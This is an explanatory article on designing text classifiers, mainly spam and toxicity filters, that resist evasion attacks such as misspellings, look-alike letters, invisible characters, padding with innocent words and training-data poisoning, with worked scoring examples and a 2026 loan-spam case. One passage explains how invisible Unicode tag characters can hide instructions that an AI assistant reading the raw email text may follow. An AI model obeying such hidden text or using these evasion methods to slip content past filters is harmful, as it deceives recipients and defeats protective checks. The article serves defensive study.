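# Designing classifiers that withstand the evasion attacks seen in practice, from misspelled spam to hidden characters

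## How a spam filter decides, and how a misspelling gets past it

A spam filter separates unwanted messages, such as fraudulent loan offers and attempts to steal passwords, from the mail its user wants to read. Most filters are built around a text classifier, a program that takes in a text and returns a label, in this case "spam" or "legitimate". Its builders collect messages that people have already labelled, rather than writing out by hand what spam looks like. A learning procedure then uses this training data to find which features go with which label.

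Spammers choose the words in their messages, so they can change them to make a filter give the wrong label. An *evasion attack* is a change made to an input after the classifier has been trained, so that the classifier mislabels it. The change, which may be as small as one swapped letter, is called a *perturbation*. A filter's designer needs to know how far protection against the perturbations spammers commonly use also protects against the most damaging ones they could use, and what drawbacks each kind of protection has. The answers depend on how the classifier gets from a message to a label.

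### From words to a score

The classifier first splits the message into *tokens*, the words or pieces of words that it treats as units. In the simplest case, a token is the text between two spaces or punctuation marks. Many classifiers then discard the order of the tokens and keep only how often each occurs. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) calls this representation a bag of words.

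A spam filter's designer must choose how finely to distinguish tokens. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, the programmer Paul Graham (2003) described a filter that kept capital letters and exclamation marks and counted words in the subject line separately. In his mail, "free" indicated spam with a probability of 65% in the body of a message and 98% in the subject line. These distinctions raised the number of tokens his filter recognised from about 23,000 to about 187,000. They also made the filter more likely to encounter a token for which it had no statistics, which is the weakness a misspelling exploits.

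Next, each token gets a weight. In naive Bayes, which Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, described as the most popular spam-filtering method of the time, the weights come from counting, and one line gives the score of a message:

score = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(token | spam) / P(token | legitimate)]

The first term reflects how common spam is overall. In the sum, P(token | spam) is the share of tokens in the spam training messages that are this token, and P(token | legitimate) is the same share for legitimate mail. The weight is therefore positive for tokens more common in spam and negative for tokens more common in legitimate mail. If the score exceeds a threshold, the filter labels the message spam. The method is called "naive" because it assumes that each word appears independently of the others, which is false of English. The assumption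 also means that each word contributes a fixed amount regardless of the words around it, so an attacker can remove one word from the sum without changing what the other words contribute. Logistic regression, another common method, calculates its weights differently but also produces a list of weights and a threshold.

### One loan offer, four versions

As an example, a filter might score the message "Fast funding approved, reply today" with these weights, invented here in place of trained ones: fast +0.6, funding +2.1, approved +1.2, reply +0.1, today +0.3. We assume that half of all mail is spam, which makes the first term zero. The weights are natural logarithms, so +2.1 means that "funding" is about eight times as common in spam as in legitimate mail. The filter blocks a message if its score is above 3.0, which corresponds to odds of about twenty to one that the message is spam. The weights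 here add up to 4.3, so the filter blocks this message.

| Version of the message | Sum of weights | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast funding approved, reply today | 0.6 + 2.1 + 1.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 | 4.3 | blocked |
| Fast fundnig approved, reply today | 0.6 + 0 + 1.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 | 2.2 | passes |
| Fast fun ding approved, reply today | 0.6 − 0.4 + 0 + 1.2 + 0.1 + 0.3 | 1.8 | passes |
| Original, plus "Meeting minutes attached, thanks" | 4.3 − 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 | 2.7 | passes |

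"Fundnig" contributes nothing because it never occurred in the training data, and the usual practice, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, is to ignore unknown words. Splitting the word works slightly better for the spammer, since "fun" is an ordinary word that leans towards legitimate mail. Both tricks hide a word that suggests spam, whereas the last version leaves all such words in place and adds words that suggest legitimate mail until the total falls below the threshold. This is called a *good word attack*. With well-chosen words, Lowd and Meek got half of the previously blocked spam past their filters by adding 150 words or fewer.

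In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, Wittel and Wu similarly separated spammers' tricks for breaking up or disguising words from "statistical" attacks, which pad the message with random or carefully chosen text.

The attacker can also guess wrong. Misspelling "approved" instead of "funding" lowers the score by only 1.2, to 3.1, so the filter still blocks the message.

A misspelling such as "fundnig" keeps its zero weight only until users report messages containing it and the builders retrain the filter. Because the token occurs only in spam, its weight may well end up higher than that of "funding", which honest people also write. Wittel and Wu thought the filter builder's great advantage was that most of what evasion produces appears only in spam. Consistent with this, Graham reported that spammers were already breaking up and misspelling words, and that he had no trouble catching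 them. Of about 1,750 spam messages in one month, four got through, and he attributed none of them to a misspelling. But his filter used message headers as well as text, and it learned from one man's mail. An attacker has a much better chance with a five-word text message and a filter that has not yet been trained on the new spelling.

### Recall, false positives and AUC

At a given threshold, a filter's *recall* is the share of bad messages it catches, and its *false positive rate* is the share of legitimate messages it wrongly flags. If a test contains 200 loan offers and 1,000 legitimate messages, and the filter flags 180 of the offers and 5 of the legitimate messages, its recall is 90% and its false positive rate is 0.5%. When the senders of the loan offers switch to "fundnig", recall drops, but the false positive rate stays the same because the legitimate messages haven't changed.

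Lowering the threshold to 2.0 would catch the misspelled offer, which scores 2.2, but it would also block a bank's genuine notice, "Application approved, reply today". With a weight of +0.7 for "application", that notice scores 2.3. The split version of the offer scores 1.8 and would still pass. Graham regarded false positives as a different kind of error from missed spam, closer to bugs.

Reporting how much spam a filter catches without reporting how many legitimate messages it flags, or the reverse, can therefore be very misleading. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested text-message apps and online filtering services on unaltered messages. The service Plino caught 83% of the spam but also flagged 65% of the legitimate messages. OOPSpam flagged only 0.5% of the legitimate messages but caught just 31% of the spam. Mezo, the best of the three apps,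 caught 92% of the spam and flagged 4% of the legitimate messages.

*AUC* measures how well the scores rank messages, independent of any threshold. It is the chance that the classifier scores a random bad message above a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The original loan offer scores 4.3 and the bank's notice scores 2.3, so this pair is ranked correctly. The misspelled offer scores 2.2, below the notice, and every such reversal lowers the AUC. The padded offer scores 2.7, still above the notice, so this pair doesn't lower the AUC, but the message passes a filter whose threshold is 3.0. An attack can therefore greatly reduce recall at the threshold in use while barely changing the AUC.

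### Models that split words into pieces

Most recent text classifiers are built on transformers, neural networks that read text as an ordered series of tokens and relate each token to the others. Tokens are often smaller than words. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) explain in *TokSuite* that the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, usually learns a fixed vocabulary from a large body of text, giving common words their own tokens and splitting rarer ones. The model then looks up each token's *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents it, and uses those numbers in its calculations.

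In such a model, "funding" may be a single token, while "fundnig" may be split into "fund", "n" and "ig". The model still uses all three pieces, and "fund" carries some of the meaning. The rest of the message also helps, since "approved, reply today" makes an offer of money more likely. But the model can recognize the whole word only if training has linked this unusual sequence of tokens to it. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) notes that language models in general have to learn separately that many different token sequences spell the same word. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) reports that models generally do better on a range of tasks when every word in the input is a single token.

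Chiuseni, Bahizire and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection*, compared classifiers on English and Swahili text messages, some of them phishing attempts. They scored each classifier by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines recall with the share of flagged messages that really are bad. Under heavy use of look-alike letters, invisible characters and misspellings, a word-counting classifier (a random forest) fell from 0.94 to 0.04. The transformer mBERT fell from 0.94 to 0.80, and the related XLM-RoBERTa from 0.96 to 0.73. Inserting and removing spaces hurt the transformers more, lowering both to between 0.62 and 0.64.

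The transformers also faced a harder test. Untargeted changes had lowered their F1 by less than 3%, so the researchers changed the tokens each transformer attended to most. But the test set had only about 71 malicious messages, and a language model wrote the disguises, so the exact figures are less reliable than the size of the gap.

Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) report even more favourable results from a smaller experiment in *Evasion Attacks*. They trained DistilBERT, a compact transformer, to recognise spam texts. It caught 66 of 71 spam messages and wrongly flagged 2 of 487 legitimate ones. They then applied a fixed series of changes to a handful of spam messages, replacing letters with digits ("netw0rk"), inserting extra spaces and adding a polite closing phrase. The classifier still caught every message it had caught before. It also caught one it had previously missed once the digits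 were added, presumably because digits inside words are themselves a sign of spam. However, the changes were not adapted to the classifier's output. Salman and colleagues used software that searched for edits that changed the output, and every system they tested, including transformers, was vulnerable.

### What the attacker has to leave intact

A spammer could get past the filter by deleting the loan offer altogether, but the message would then earn nothing. Defence is possible only because a person must still be able to read the message and act on it. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, observed that a spammer will not alter a message so much that it no longer helps to sell the product. One of the four messages that got past Graham's filter came close to that point. It contained some neutral text about a new homepage, followed by a link. Graham expected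 few people to respond to such messages and thought they might not make money.

People read misspelled text very well. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) reviews psychological work showing that readers cope with words whose inner letters are scrambled, often with little effort. Computerworld's *Uh-oh* quotes the filter author John Graham-Cumming as saying that most spam recipients know what "V1agra" means, while basic word-blocking software might not catch it.

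The recipient must also still be able to act on the message, and a misspelled link doesn't work. Salman and colleagues therefore limited visible edits to one character in each of the 500 most frequent spam keywords and left web addresses, email addresses and phone numbers unchanged. They also tested whether their hidden edits survived delivery to real phones. Invisible characters and look-alike letters arrived intact, but the sending app corrupted a control character that reverses the order in which text appears.

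Researchers often express how much an attacker may change as an *edit distance*, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. "Fun ding" is at distance 1 from "funding". "Fundnig" is at distance 2, because a swap counts as two substitutions. There are 383 strings of lower-case letters at distance 1 from "funding", and learning one of them doesn't help a whole-word filter recognize the other 382. Edit distance is only a rough stand-in for readability, because "finding" is also one edit away but readers wouldn't take it for an offer of money.

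A *threat model* combines such limits in a description of what the attacker wants, knows, can change and has the resources to do. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) organises its threat model around the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. In a threat model for the loan offer, we might assume that the sender wants this message to reach as many inboxes as possible, knows that the filter weighs words but not what the weights are, can alter anything except the phone number, and can send a few dozen test messages. If the sender also knew the weights, they would not have to guess, because they could work out that "funding" is the only single word whose removal brings the score below 3.0.

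*Robustness to observed attacks* is how well a classifier does on the attacks real attackers use, weighted by how often they use them. *Worst-case robustness* is how well it does when the attacker changes each input in the most damaging way the rules of the test allow.

Evasion leaves the classifier unchanged, whereas in *poisoning* the attacker tampers with the training data so that the classifier learns the wrong weights. A lender could send many harmless newsletters that mention "funding" and have accomplices mark them as legitimate. After the next retraining, the word's weight might fall from +2.1 to +0.5, and the original offer, correctly spelled, would score 2.7 and pass. The two attacks can overlap in practice, since any filter that learns from user reports also learns from messages that spammers wrote to evade it. If enough reported spam contains "meeting" and "minutes", the filter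 learns to associate those words with spam, and genuine minutes score closer to spam.

### Spam before images

Graham traced statistical spam filtering to two papers from 1998. The better of the two filters they described caught 92% of spam, with 1.16% false positives. Within a few years, such filters worked well enough that spammers tried to evade them. Research mostly lagged behind. Tom Fawcett, at Hewlett-Packard Laboratories, complained that researchers generally treated spam as a static text classification problem, and urged them to study filtering in live mail.

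In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues modelled the filter and the spammer as opponents in a game, assuming that each knew everything relevant about the other. Lowd and Meek dropped that assumption in *Adversarial Learning* in 2005 and showed that an attacker could learn enough about a simple filter to evade it by sending it test messages. Meanwhile, spammers were moving their text into images. As Biggio and Roli recount, defenders responded with software that extracts text from images, and spammers then added random visual noise that defeated the software.

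In 2014, Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for people to notice could make neural networks misidentify the objects in photographs, and most of the attention shifted to such attacks. By late 2017, Biggio and Roli had counted more than 150 papers on them from the previous two years. Many of those papers dated the whole field to 2014. Biggio and Roli wrote their survey partly to correct that mistake, because the newer work was rediscovering phenomena that researchers had already explored on simpler classifiers, including spam filters.

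## Finding out which attacks are in use

For about three months in 2026, a phishing operation sent business-loan emails with an invisible character in the middle of the word "funding", much like the invented loan offer that slipped past a filter as "fun ding". Microsoft's researchers found the emails with a search they had designed for a different kind of attack. People who build filters can't count on such luck, so they need steady sources of observed attacks and need to know what each source leaves out.

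### Where observed attacks come from

One easy way to find out which attacks are in use is to have software check every incoming message for a *signature*, a fixed pattern such as a particular character or phrase. This gives a daily count of matches, but it finds only patterns that someone has already thought to look for.

Reports from users fill part of that gap, because they cover messages that reached an inbox. But people report only what they notice, and they don't agree on what spam is. *On the relevance of spam feeds* (Musat and Petre, 2010) describes a job site that kept sending its newsletter to people who had unsubscribed. Those people might well report it, but many others still wanted it, so a filter couldn't simply block it.

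The defender's staff can also read samples of messages. Flagged messages contain plenty of attacks, but only ones the filter has caught. To find the attacks it misses, staff have to read many delivered messages. If one delivered message in 10,000 is a disguised attack, a random sample of 10,000 will contain one on average, and about 37% of such samples will contain none.

Many email companies run spamtraps, which the anti-abuse industry group M3AAWG (2016) describes as servers set up to receive spam so that researchers can study it. Musat and Petre, of the security company BitDefender, planted email addresses on discussion groups, on sites promising free prizes and on websites with weak security. They also set up a server that appeared to forward anyone's mail. Spammers sent the server large numbers of messages, but nearly all followed one or two templates, and the pair lost interest in it.

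Mail is private, so outside researchers rarely see the evasion attacks in it. Comments on public platforms are much easier to collect, and people misspell insults there to get them past automated moderation. Most of the published data on how people disguise words comes from these comments.

### A search for hidden instructions finds loan spam

In September 2026, Microsoft described a signature it had written to find emails that use *ASCII smuggling*. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a code, contains a little-used block of "tag" characters, including an invisible copy of every ordinary English letter, digit and punctuation mark. An attacker can use these characters to hide instructions in an email. The recipient can't see the instructions, but an AI assistant that reads the raw text may follow them.

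The first version of Microsoft's detection rule matched any character in Unicode's tag block, so it kept matching legitimate messages that contained the flag emojis of England, Scotland or Wales, which are built from tag characters. The Welsh flag, for example, is a plain flag followed by invisible characters that spell "gbwls" and a closing tag. After Microsoft excluded the flags, most of the remaining matches came from email-security gateways, mailbox providers, and researchers forwarding or testing such messages. These matches were harmless and gave Microsoft a baseline for spotting real attacks.

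On Sunday 8 February 2026 the signature matched about 21,000 messages. The next day it matched more than 1.3 million. The jump doesn't seem to be just the end of a weekend lull, because Harper, in *Microsoft Exposes Sneaky Unicode Trick Hiding In Millions Of Emails*, read Microsoft's chart as showing only 5,000 to 20,000 matches at the start of that week too.

Microsoft's researchers then read a sample of the messages and found no hidden instructions. The sender had put a single invisible tag character inside words such as "funding", so software received "fun", the hidden character and "ding". A signature for the exact string "funding" would not match the altered word. A classifier might split it into unfamiliar tokens, unless the filter had first removed invisible characters.

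The hidden character was useful mainly as a lead for further investigation. Most of the messages came from about 150 sender domains with names like "guardiangrowthfunding" and "digitalcapitalboost", and the 20 busiest names were combinations of just 28 words. This campaign accounted for about 96% of the signature's matches. It sent its mail through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email-marketing platform with a good reputation among filters, and about 92% of the volume in two measured weeks came from a single range of network addresses. Filters couldn't safely block the whole range because it also carried legitimate newsletters.

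In its first phase, the operation sent between 1 million and 2.37 million messages each weekday and almost none at weekends, which Microsoft considered typical of scheduled bulk sending. By late March the weekday volume had fallen by roughly 80%. It dropped sharply again after Friday 15 May, and a trickle of messages continued until mid-June.

These dates cover only the campaign's use of tag characters. According to TNW's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word*, the security company Fortra had documented the wider campaign in September 2025, when the campaign was using the same platform to target people applying for loans from the US Small Business Administration. The campaign also continued after it stopped using tag characters. A defender who watched only the signature's daily count would have seen the problem nearly disappear in May, even though the loan emails kept coming.

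### The date of the peak, and the 99% figure

The size of the campaign's peak is more reliable than its date. Microsoft puts the peak on 11 February in a chart caption, at over 2.3 million messages, and on 26 February in the text, at 2.37 million. Both could be true, because the chart covers only about a week on either side of the jump and wouldn't show a higher count later in the month. Harper read the chart as showing 2.37 million on 11 February, the same number the text gives for 26 February, but he also dated the original jump a day too early, so his reading doesn't settle the matter. TNW noticed the conflict too, and pointed out that Ars Technica had reported a third figure, 2.5 million within four days of the start.

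Microsoft also reported that its filter flagged over 99% of the messages through layers that did not depend on detecting the tag characters. Those layers use signals such as the reputation of the sender and of any links, imitation of a known brand, and the output of a machine-learning classifier. TNW concluded that the evasion had failed.

That is a fair conclusion for Microsoft's filter as a whole, but the figure doesn't show whether the hidden character fooled the text classifier, because Microsoft didn't report how many messages each layer flagged. A message that fooled the classifier would still count towards the 99% if another layer blocked it because its domain had a bad reputation. Measuring the hidden character's effect would require running the same emails through the classifier with and without it. Even if the filter missed just under 1% of messages, that could be more than 20,000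 on the busiest day.

ActiveCampaign made such a comparison and told Microsoft that its own moderation system gave messages with invisible characters the same verdicts as the plain versions, so the characters apparently made no difference to that system. But ActiveCampaign had been relaying the messages for months, so the system may often have judged both versions acceptable.

Microsoft's *Trend spotting email techniques* (2021) described campaigns that used invisible characters to break up keywords in the body or subject line of an email. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks on the internet, later examined a phishing message whose subject line contained soft hyphens, which usually don't show on screen. Its analyst considered this unusual, and in a quick web search found only one other mention, the Microsoft article. The lack of reports may be due as much to how little defenders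 publish as to how rarely spammers use the technique.

The 2026 campaign stood out for its scale and its use of tag characters. These may have been a poor choice, because they are so rare in ordinary mail that their presence is strong evidence of abuse.

### Mining misspellings by sound

A signature works well for a trick that uses one unusual character, but misspellings are harder to search for because a single word has hundreds of them. Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) present a method called ANTHRO in *Perturbations in the Wild*. They collected real text written by people and looked for words that sounded like a known word but were spelled differently.

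Le and colleagues' method builds on Soundex, an old scheme for indexing surnames by sound. Soundex keeps the first letter of a name, drops the vowels and replaces the remaining consonants with digits, using the same digit for similar sounds. "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. Le and colleagues' version also treats look-alike characters as the letters they imitate, so "0" counts as "o" and "@" as "a". It can keep more than one letter at the start, which separates words that Soundex would give the same code.

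With the first two letters kept, "democrats" becomes DE5263, where m gives 5, c gives 2, r gives 6 and t gives 3. "DemokRATs" gets the same code because k and c share a digit. Since unrelated words can sound alike, ANTHRO also limits the edit distance between the two spellings. Ignoring capitals, "DemokRATs" is at distance 1 from "democrats", so it passes. "Dirrrty" is at distance 2 from "dirty", so a limit of 1 misses it. A looser limit finds more real misspellings but also more words that mean something else.

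The misspelling "fundnig" would pass the sound test because it has the same consonants as "funding" in the same order, but ANTHRO would find it only with a distance limit of at least 2. It wouldn't find "fun ding" if it stored the two halves as separate words. It also doesn't look for innocent text added to a message. ANTHRO can therefore measure how people misspell words, but not how often they use other tricks.

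Le and colleagues applied the method to more than 18 million texts from nine datasets, including hateful comments, rumours on Twitter and sensitive search queries, and extracted over 600,000 perturbations. *CRYPTEXT* (Le, Ye and colleagues, 2023) turned the approach into a searchable database of more than 2 million tokens, which include both correct and altered spellings. Users can look up a word's variants, convert altered text back to standard spelling, or track how often Reddit users write each variant. A program regularly collected recent tweets to add new spellings.

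Many of CrypText's entries are not evasion attacks. Someone who writes "democRATs" is making a point about Democrats and probably wants everyone, including moderators, to understand it, while someone who writes "suic1de" may well be trying to avoid a filter. CrypText includes both because its definition of a perturbation doesn't require that a classifier get it wrong. A defender therefore can't measure how often people try to evade moderation just by counting the entries.

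### How people misspell, and how machines do

Researchers had been testing classifiers with misspellings generated by fixed rules. TextBugger, for example, swaps, deletes or replaces letters to imitate typing errors, and VIPER adds accents. DeepWordBug, in the version tested here, uses homoglyphs, which are characters that look like others but have different codes. To find out whether people write this way, Le and colleagues generated every variant that each method could produce for a list of offensive words. They checked how many of these variants appeared in 34 million online news comments. For the five most common words, they also counted the variants that at least 50 different Reddit users had written.

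| Source of the misspellings | Also used on Reddit | Also found in news comments |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 51.6% | 7.1% |
| VIPER | 3.2% | 0.13% |
| DeepWordBug | 0% | 0.27% |
| ANTHRO | 82.4% | 55.7% |

ANTHRO has an advantage here because all its misspellings came from people. The low figures for the other three are more informative. VIPER and DeepWordBug generate disguises that commenters almost never use, at least for offensive words. These figures are weak evidence about spammers, who can use software to insert odd characters instead of typing each one.

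People also alter words in ways that rule-based generators at the time did not. They capitalise part of a word to bring out a second meaning, put hyphens in the middle ("de-pres-sion"), stretch letters ("diiirty") or write a word as it sounds. A machine may turn "garbage" into "gabrage", or "dumb" into "dub", which is no longer an insult. Le and colleagues showed crowd workers and professional annotators pairs of altered sentences. These readers chose ANTHRO's version more often than TextBugger's, both as closer to the original meaning and as more likely to have been written by a person.

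The difference affects how well defences work. Le and colleagues put the spelling corrector NeuSpell in front of classifiers that already standardised accents and homoglyphs. The average success rate of TextBugger's attacks fell from about 81% to 66%, while ANTHRO's started at the same level but fell only to 74%. NeuSpell was trained on common and randomly generated misspellings, so it was better suited to TextBugger's. A designer who tested the corrector only against TextBugger would have overestimated how much it helps against the altered spellings people write.

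### Perspective, and what training on real misspellings gained

Perspective, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores how toxic (rude or hateful) a comment is. Publishers and platforms including the New York Times and Reddit have used it. Le and colleagues gave it 200 toxic comments, which it scored at 0.95. When they replaced randomly chosen words with misspellings that people had really used, the score fell to 0.90 with a quarter of the words changed and to 0.82 with half changed.

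They call this score precision, which normally means the share of flagged messages that are bad. But they describe all 200 comments as toxic, and a test with no harmless comments can't produce a false alarm, so the figure makes more sense as recall. The test doesn't measure how many innocent misspellings Perspective would flag.

Half the words in a comment is also a lot to misspell, so Perspective probably scores higher than 0.82 on typical comments. But its score dropped to 0.12 in another test, where the attacker picked the most important words in each comment and tried misspellings from both ANTHRO and TextBugger until the classifier got the comment wrong. The drop was mostly due to the attacker being able to choose which words to change and try different replacements.

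Le and colleagues also trained a classifier based on BERT, a widely used transformer, adding examples altered with mined misspellings to its training data. They took the misspellings from a separate collection of news comments so that the classifier wouldn't simply memorise the ones in the test. On randomly misspelled comments, its score stayed fairly steady, and it beat Perspective by 3 to 14%.

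The gain held up much less well against an attacker who searched. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded on a dataset of toxic comments. In the last column, the attacker could also use misspellings generated by TextBugger.

| Classifier | Human misspellings only | Human and machine-made misspellings |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, no added defence | 72% | 82% |
| BERT trained on mined misspellings | 41% | 72% |
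| Classifier that reads only sound codes | 14% | 86% |

Training on observed misspellings cut the success of attacks with human misspellings by almost half, but it helped only a little once the attacker could add other kinds. The classifier that read only the sound of each word was the best of the three against misspellings that preserve the sound, but slightly worse than undefended BERT against the mixture, which includes misspellings that change the sound. The same pattern appeared on a dataset of cyberbullying. A defence can do well on observed attacks because it relies on something they have in common, and it can then fail against an attacker who learns what that is and avoids it.

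Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) later tested Perspective on more kinds of perturbation in *ContiGuard*, altering comments in nine ways and testing each separately. Accuracy averaged 64.7%, about a quarter lower than on ordinary text. It was highest for inserted symbols, at 77.2%, and lowest for abbreviations and slang, at 50.9%, about the same as random guessing. An abbreviation such as "BTM" for "bite me" keeps neither the sound nor the spelling of the original, so ANTHRO wouldn't find it either.

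Researchers can repeat these tests only until 31 December 2026, when Perspective will close, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped taking new requests for access in February and won't help users move to another service.

### Misspellings that people have checked

Automatic mining makes mistakes, and a defender who tests a classifier on them may wrongly record that it missed an insult. Ye, Le and Lee (2025) built a smaller collection, *NoisyHate*, to avoid this. They mined perturbations of toxic words from online text and had people check them. In the first version (2023), crowd workers' checks reduced the set from 2,120 samples to 1,707 and then to 1,339. The checks removed more than a third of the mined samples, which suggests that using the much larger automatic collections unchecked is risky.

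The best detector in the original tests scored 67.2% on NoisyHate. Most of the newer methods that Kang and colleagues tried did better, and their own system, ContiGuard, did best. ContiGuard updates a classifier as new kinds of perturbation appear and uses a large language model to suggest what an altered comment might mean. Although it had trained on machine-made perturbations, it was more accurate on NoisyHate than on the machine-made test set. Kang and colleagues say this is because the perturbations people write are milder than the extreme ones in their own data.

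This suggests that preparing for harsh attacks can also protect against ordinary ones. But ContiGuard did better on NoisyHate when it trained on 20 to 60% of the machine-made data than when it trained on all of it. Kang and colleagues think that less training on extreme perturbations makes it easier for the classifier to adapt to mild ones. They inferred this from the trend in accuracy and did not test it separately. If they are right, a designer who trains only for the worst attacks loses some accuracy on the common ones.

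### Why attack data misleads

All of this data comes from attacks that somebody found. A filter's logs are full of messages that the filter or one of its signatures already recognises. The loan campaign appeared in Microsoft's counts because Microsoft was looking for tag characters. If the sender had used a character that no signature covered, the emails would have been much harder to link to an evasion technique.

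Investigators who start from delivered mail have the opposite problem, because they see only the attacks that filters missed. In Channel Insider's *Fortra Warns Scripted Sparrow is Scaling Global BEC Attacks*, a Fortra researcher named Wilson says his team sees "the stuff that makes it through all of the filters". Someone who studied only those messages would badly underestimate the filters, and relying only on the filters' logs might lead to the reverse mistake. A defender needs both sources, along with an estimate of how much mail each represents.

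Search terms introduce a similar bias on public platforms. In their work on CrypText, Le and colleagues found that 67% of the tweets Twitter returned for "democrats" in November 2021 were negative. When they added misspelled versions of the word to the search, the share rose to 87%. For "vaccine", it rose from 46% to 61%. A dataset collected by searching only for correctly spelled words will therefore leave out many hostile posts.

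Large campaigns can also distort measurements of a filter's recall. Suppose a filter receives a million disguised messages in a month, 960,000 from one campaign and 40,000 spread evenly over 20 small ones. If it catches 99% of the large campaign and 40% of each small one, its recall is 96.6% over all messages but averages 43% when each campaign counts equally. The first figure describes how well the filter protected its users that month, while the second is a better guide to how it will handle the next campaign, which may look nothing like the large one.

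Musat and Petre met this problem when they compared BitDefender's own spam collection with one the whole industry used. They took 21,648 messages that their filter had missed and grouped similar ones into 3,254 campaigns. The industry collection supplied nearly 30% of the messages, but the majority of messages in only about 18% of the campaigns. They expected the benefit of adding it to be closer to the lower figure, because a filter that has learned to recognise a campaign gains little from thousands more copies of the same message.

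The labels can be wrong as well. Musat and Petre looked in their spam collection for senders whose messages arrived in small, regular numbers, as newsletters do, instead of in bursts. Close to 80% of the messages they picked out this way were legitimate. A filter trained on the uncleaned collection would have learned to block some mail that people wanted.

Correct labels often arrive late. When Musat and Petre checked the network addresses in their spam against popular blacklists, most were already listed but some weren't, and more of the links were missing from the lists. A defender who takes labels from such lists will count the newest attacks as legitimate mail until the lists are updated. New waves of spam also lowered detection rates at the same time for all the products they compared, so checking with a second filter wouldn't necessarily have helped.

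Published reports lag further behind. Microsoft described the loan campaign seven months after the jump in February, by which time the sender had largely given up the trick. Defenders who read about it in September could still easily remove tag characters, in case another spammer tried the same thing. They would have had to look at new mail to find out what this sender was doing by then.

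## Choosing which attacker to defend against

A defender who knows which disguises spammers used last month still has to choose whether the next filter should withstand those observed attacks or worst-case ones. The choice can change which filter is best, because changes that make a filter harder to fool usually make it slightly worse at catching ordinary spam.

### The two aims as formulas

Both aims start from a *loss*, a number for how badly the filter did on one message. The simplest loss is 1 if the filter's label is wrong and 0 if it is right. For observed attacks, the defender wants a low average:

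L_observed(f) = Σₖ wₖ × [average over (x, y) of ℓ(f(tₖ(x)), y)]

Here f is the filter, x a message, y its true label and ℓ the loss. Each tₖ is one way in which senders alter messages, such as swapping two letters, and t₀ leaves the message alone. The weight wₖ is the share of messages that arrive altered by tₖ, so the weights add up to 1. An alteration that spammers use in one message out of a thousand barely affects the total, even if it always gets past the filter.

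For the worst case, the defender wants a low value of a different average:

L_worst(f) = average over (x, y) of [max over x′ in A(x) of ℓ(f(x′), y)]

The allowed set, A(x), contains every version of x that the rules let the attacker send, including x itself. The maximum is taken over these versions without weighting them, so it picks the one on which the filter does worst, even if no one has ever sent it. For legitimate mail, A(x) contains only x, because the sender isn't trying to evade the filter.

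*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) uses the same kind of expression for image classifiers, where the attacker may change every pixel slightly. Kannan and colleagues got better results by training on the sum of the worst-case loss and the ordinary loss on unaltered images, so a designer can train for attacked and unaltered inputs at once.

Suppose a spammer sends 100 copies of the invented loan offer, of which 90 are unaltered, 6 have two letters swapped in "approved" and 4 have "funding" misspelled as "fundnig". The filter misses only the copies with "fundnig", so its observed loss on this spam is 0.04. If the rules allow any one swap of neighbouring letters, its worst-case loss is 1, because the spammer could have sent "fundnig" every time.

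If A(x) includes every disguise that real senders use, a filter with a low worst-case loss also has a low observed loss, because an average can't exceed a maximum. But a low worst-case loss doesn't limit the loss on disguises outside A(x), and the protection may stop abruptly at the edge of that set. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, tested a classifier of handwritten digits that had been hardened against small changes to every pixel and that nobody had yet broken under those rules. They changed only the background around each digit, but by as much as they liked. The classifier's accuracy fell to zero, though the digits were still easy to read. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the classifier, after a median of six tries and with no knowledge of the model.

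### The break-even share

Suppose a defender has a standard filter and a hardened one, with thresholds set so that both wrongly flag the same share of legitimate mail. If the shares differed, one filter could have higher recall just because its threshold was lower.

Let p be the share of spam that arrives disguised. The standard filter catches a share r of plain spam and s of attacked spam. The hardened filter loses a on plain spam and gains b on attacked spam. Their recalls over all spam are:

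standard = (1 − p) × r + p × s

hardened = (1 − p) × (r − a) + p × (s + b)

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves p × b − (1 − p) × a. The hardened filter is better when this is positive, and the two filters tie when p × b = (1 − p) × a. Solving for p gives the break-even share:

p* = a / (a + b)

If the standard filter catches 98% of plain spam and 60% of attacked spam, and the hardened filter catches 96% and 90%, then a is 2 points, b is 30 points and p* is 2/32, or 6.25%.

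| Share of spam that is attacked | Recall, standard filter | Recall, hardened filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.0% | 96.0% |
| 5% | 96.1% | 95.7% |
| 6.25% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| 10% | 94.2% | 95.4% |
| 20% | 90.4% | 94.8% |

Near the break-even share, choosing the wrong filter does little harm, which helps because p is hard to measure precisely. If staff read 1,000 random spam messages and find 60 disguised ones, they would estimate p at 6%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.5% to 7.5%, so either filter could be the better choice.

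Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) reach a similar formula in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. They assume that every attack fools the normal model and that the robust model has the same error rate on attacked inputs as on ordinary ones. If the normal model's accuracy is A and the robust one's is A − z, then a is z and b is A − z, so the break-even share is z/A. With a normal model that is 95% accurate and attacks in 1% of inputs, the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth building. These assumptions overstate the robust model's benefit, since real hardening stops only some attacks. The calculation also leaves out the computation needed to train the robust model, which Raff and colleagues put at 100 to more than 1,000 times the usual amount.

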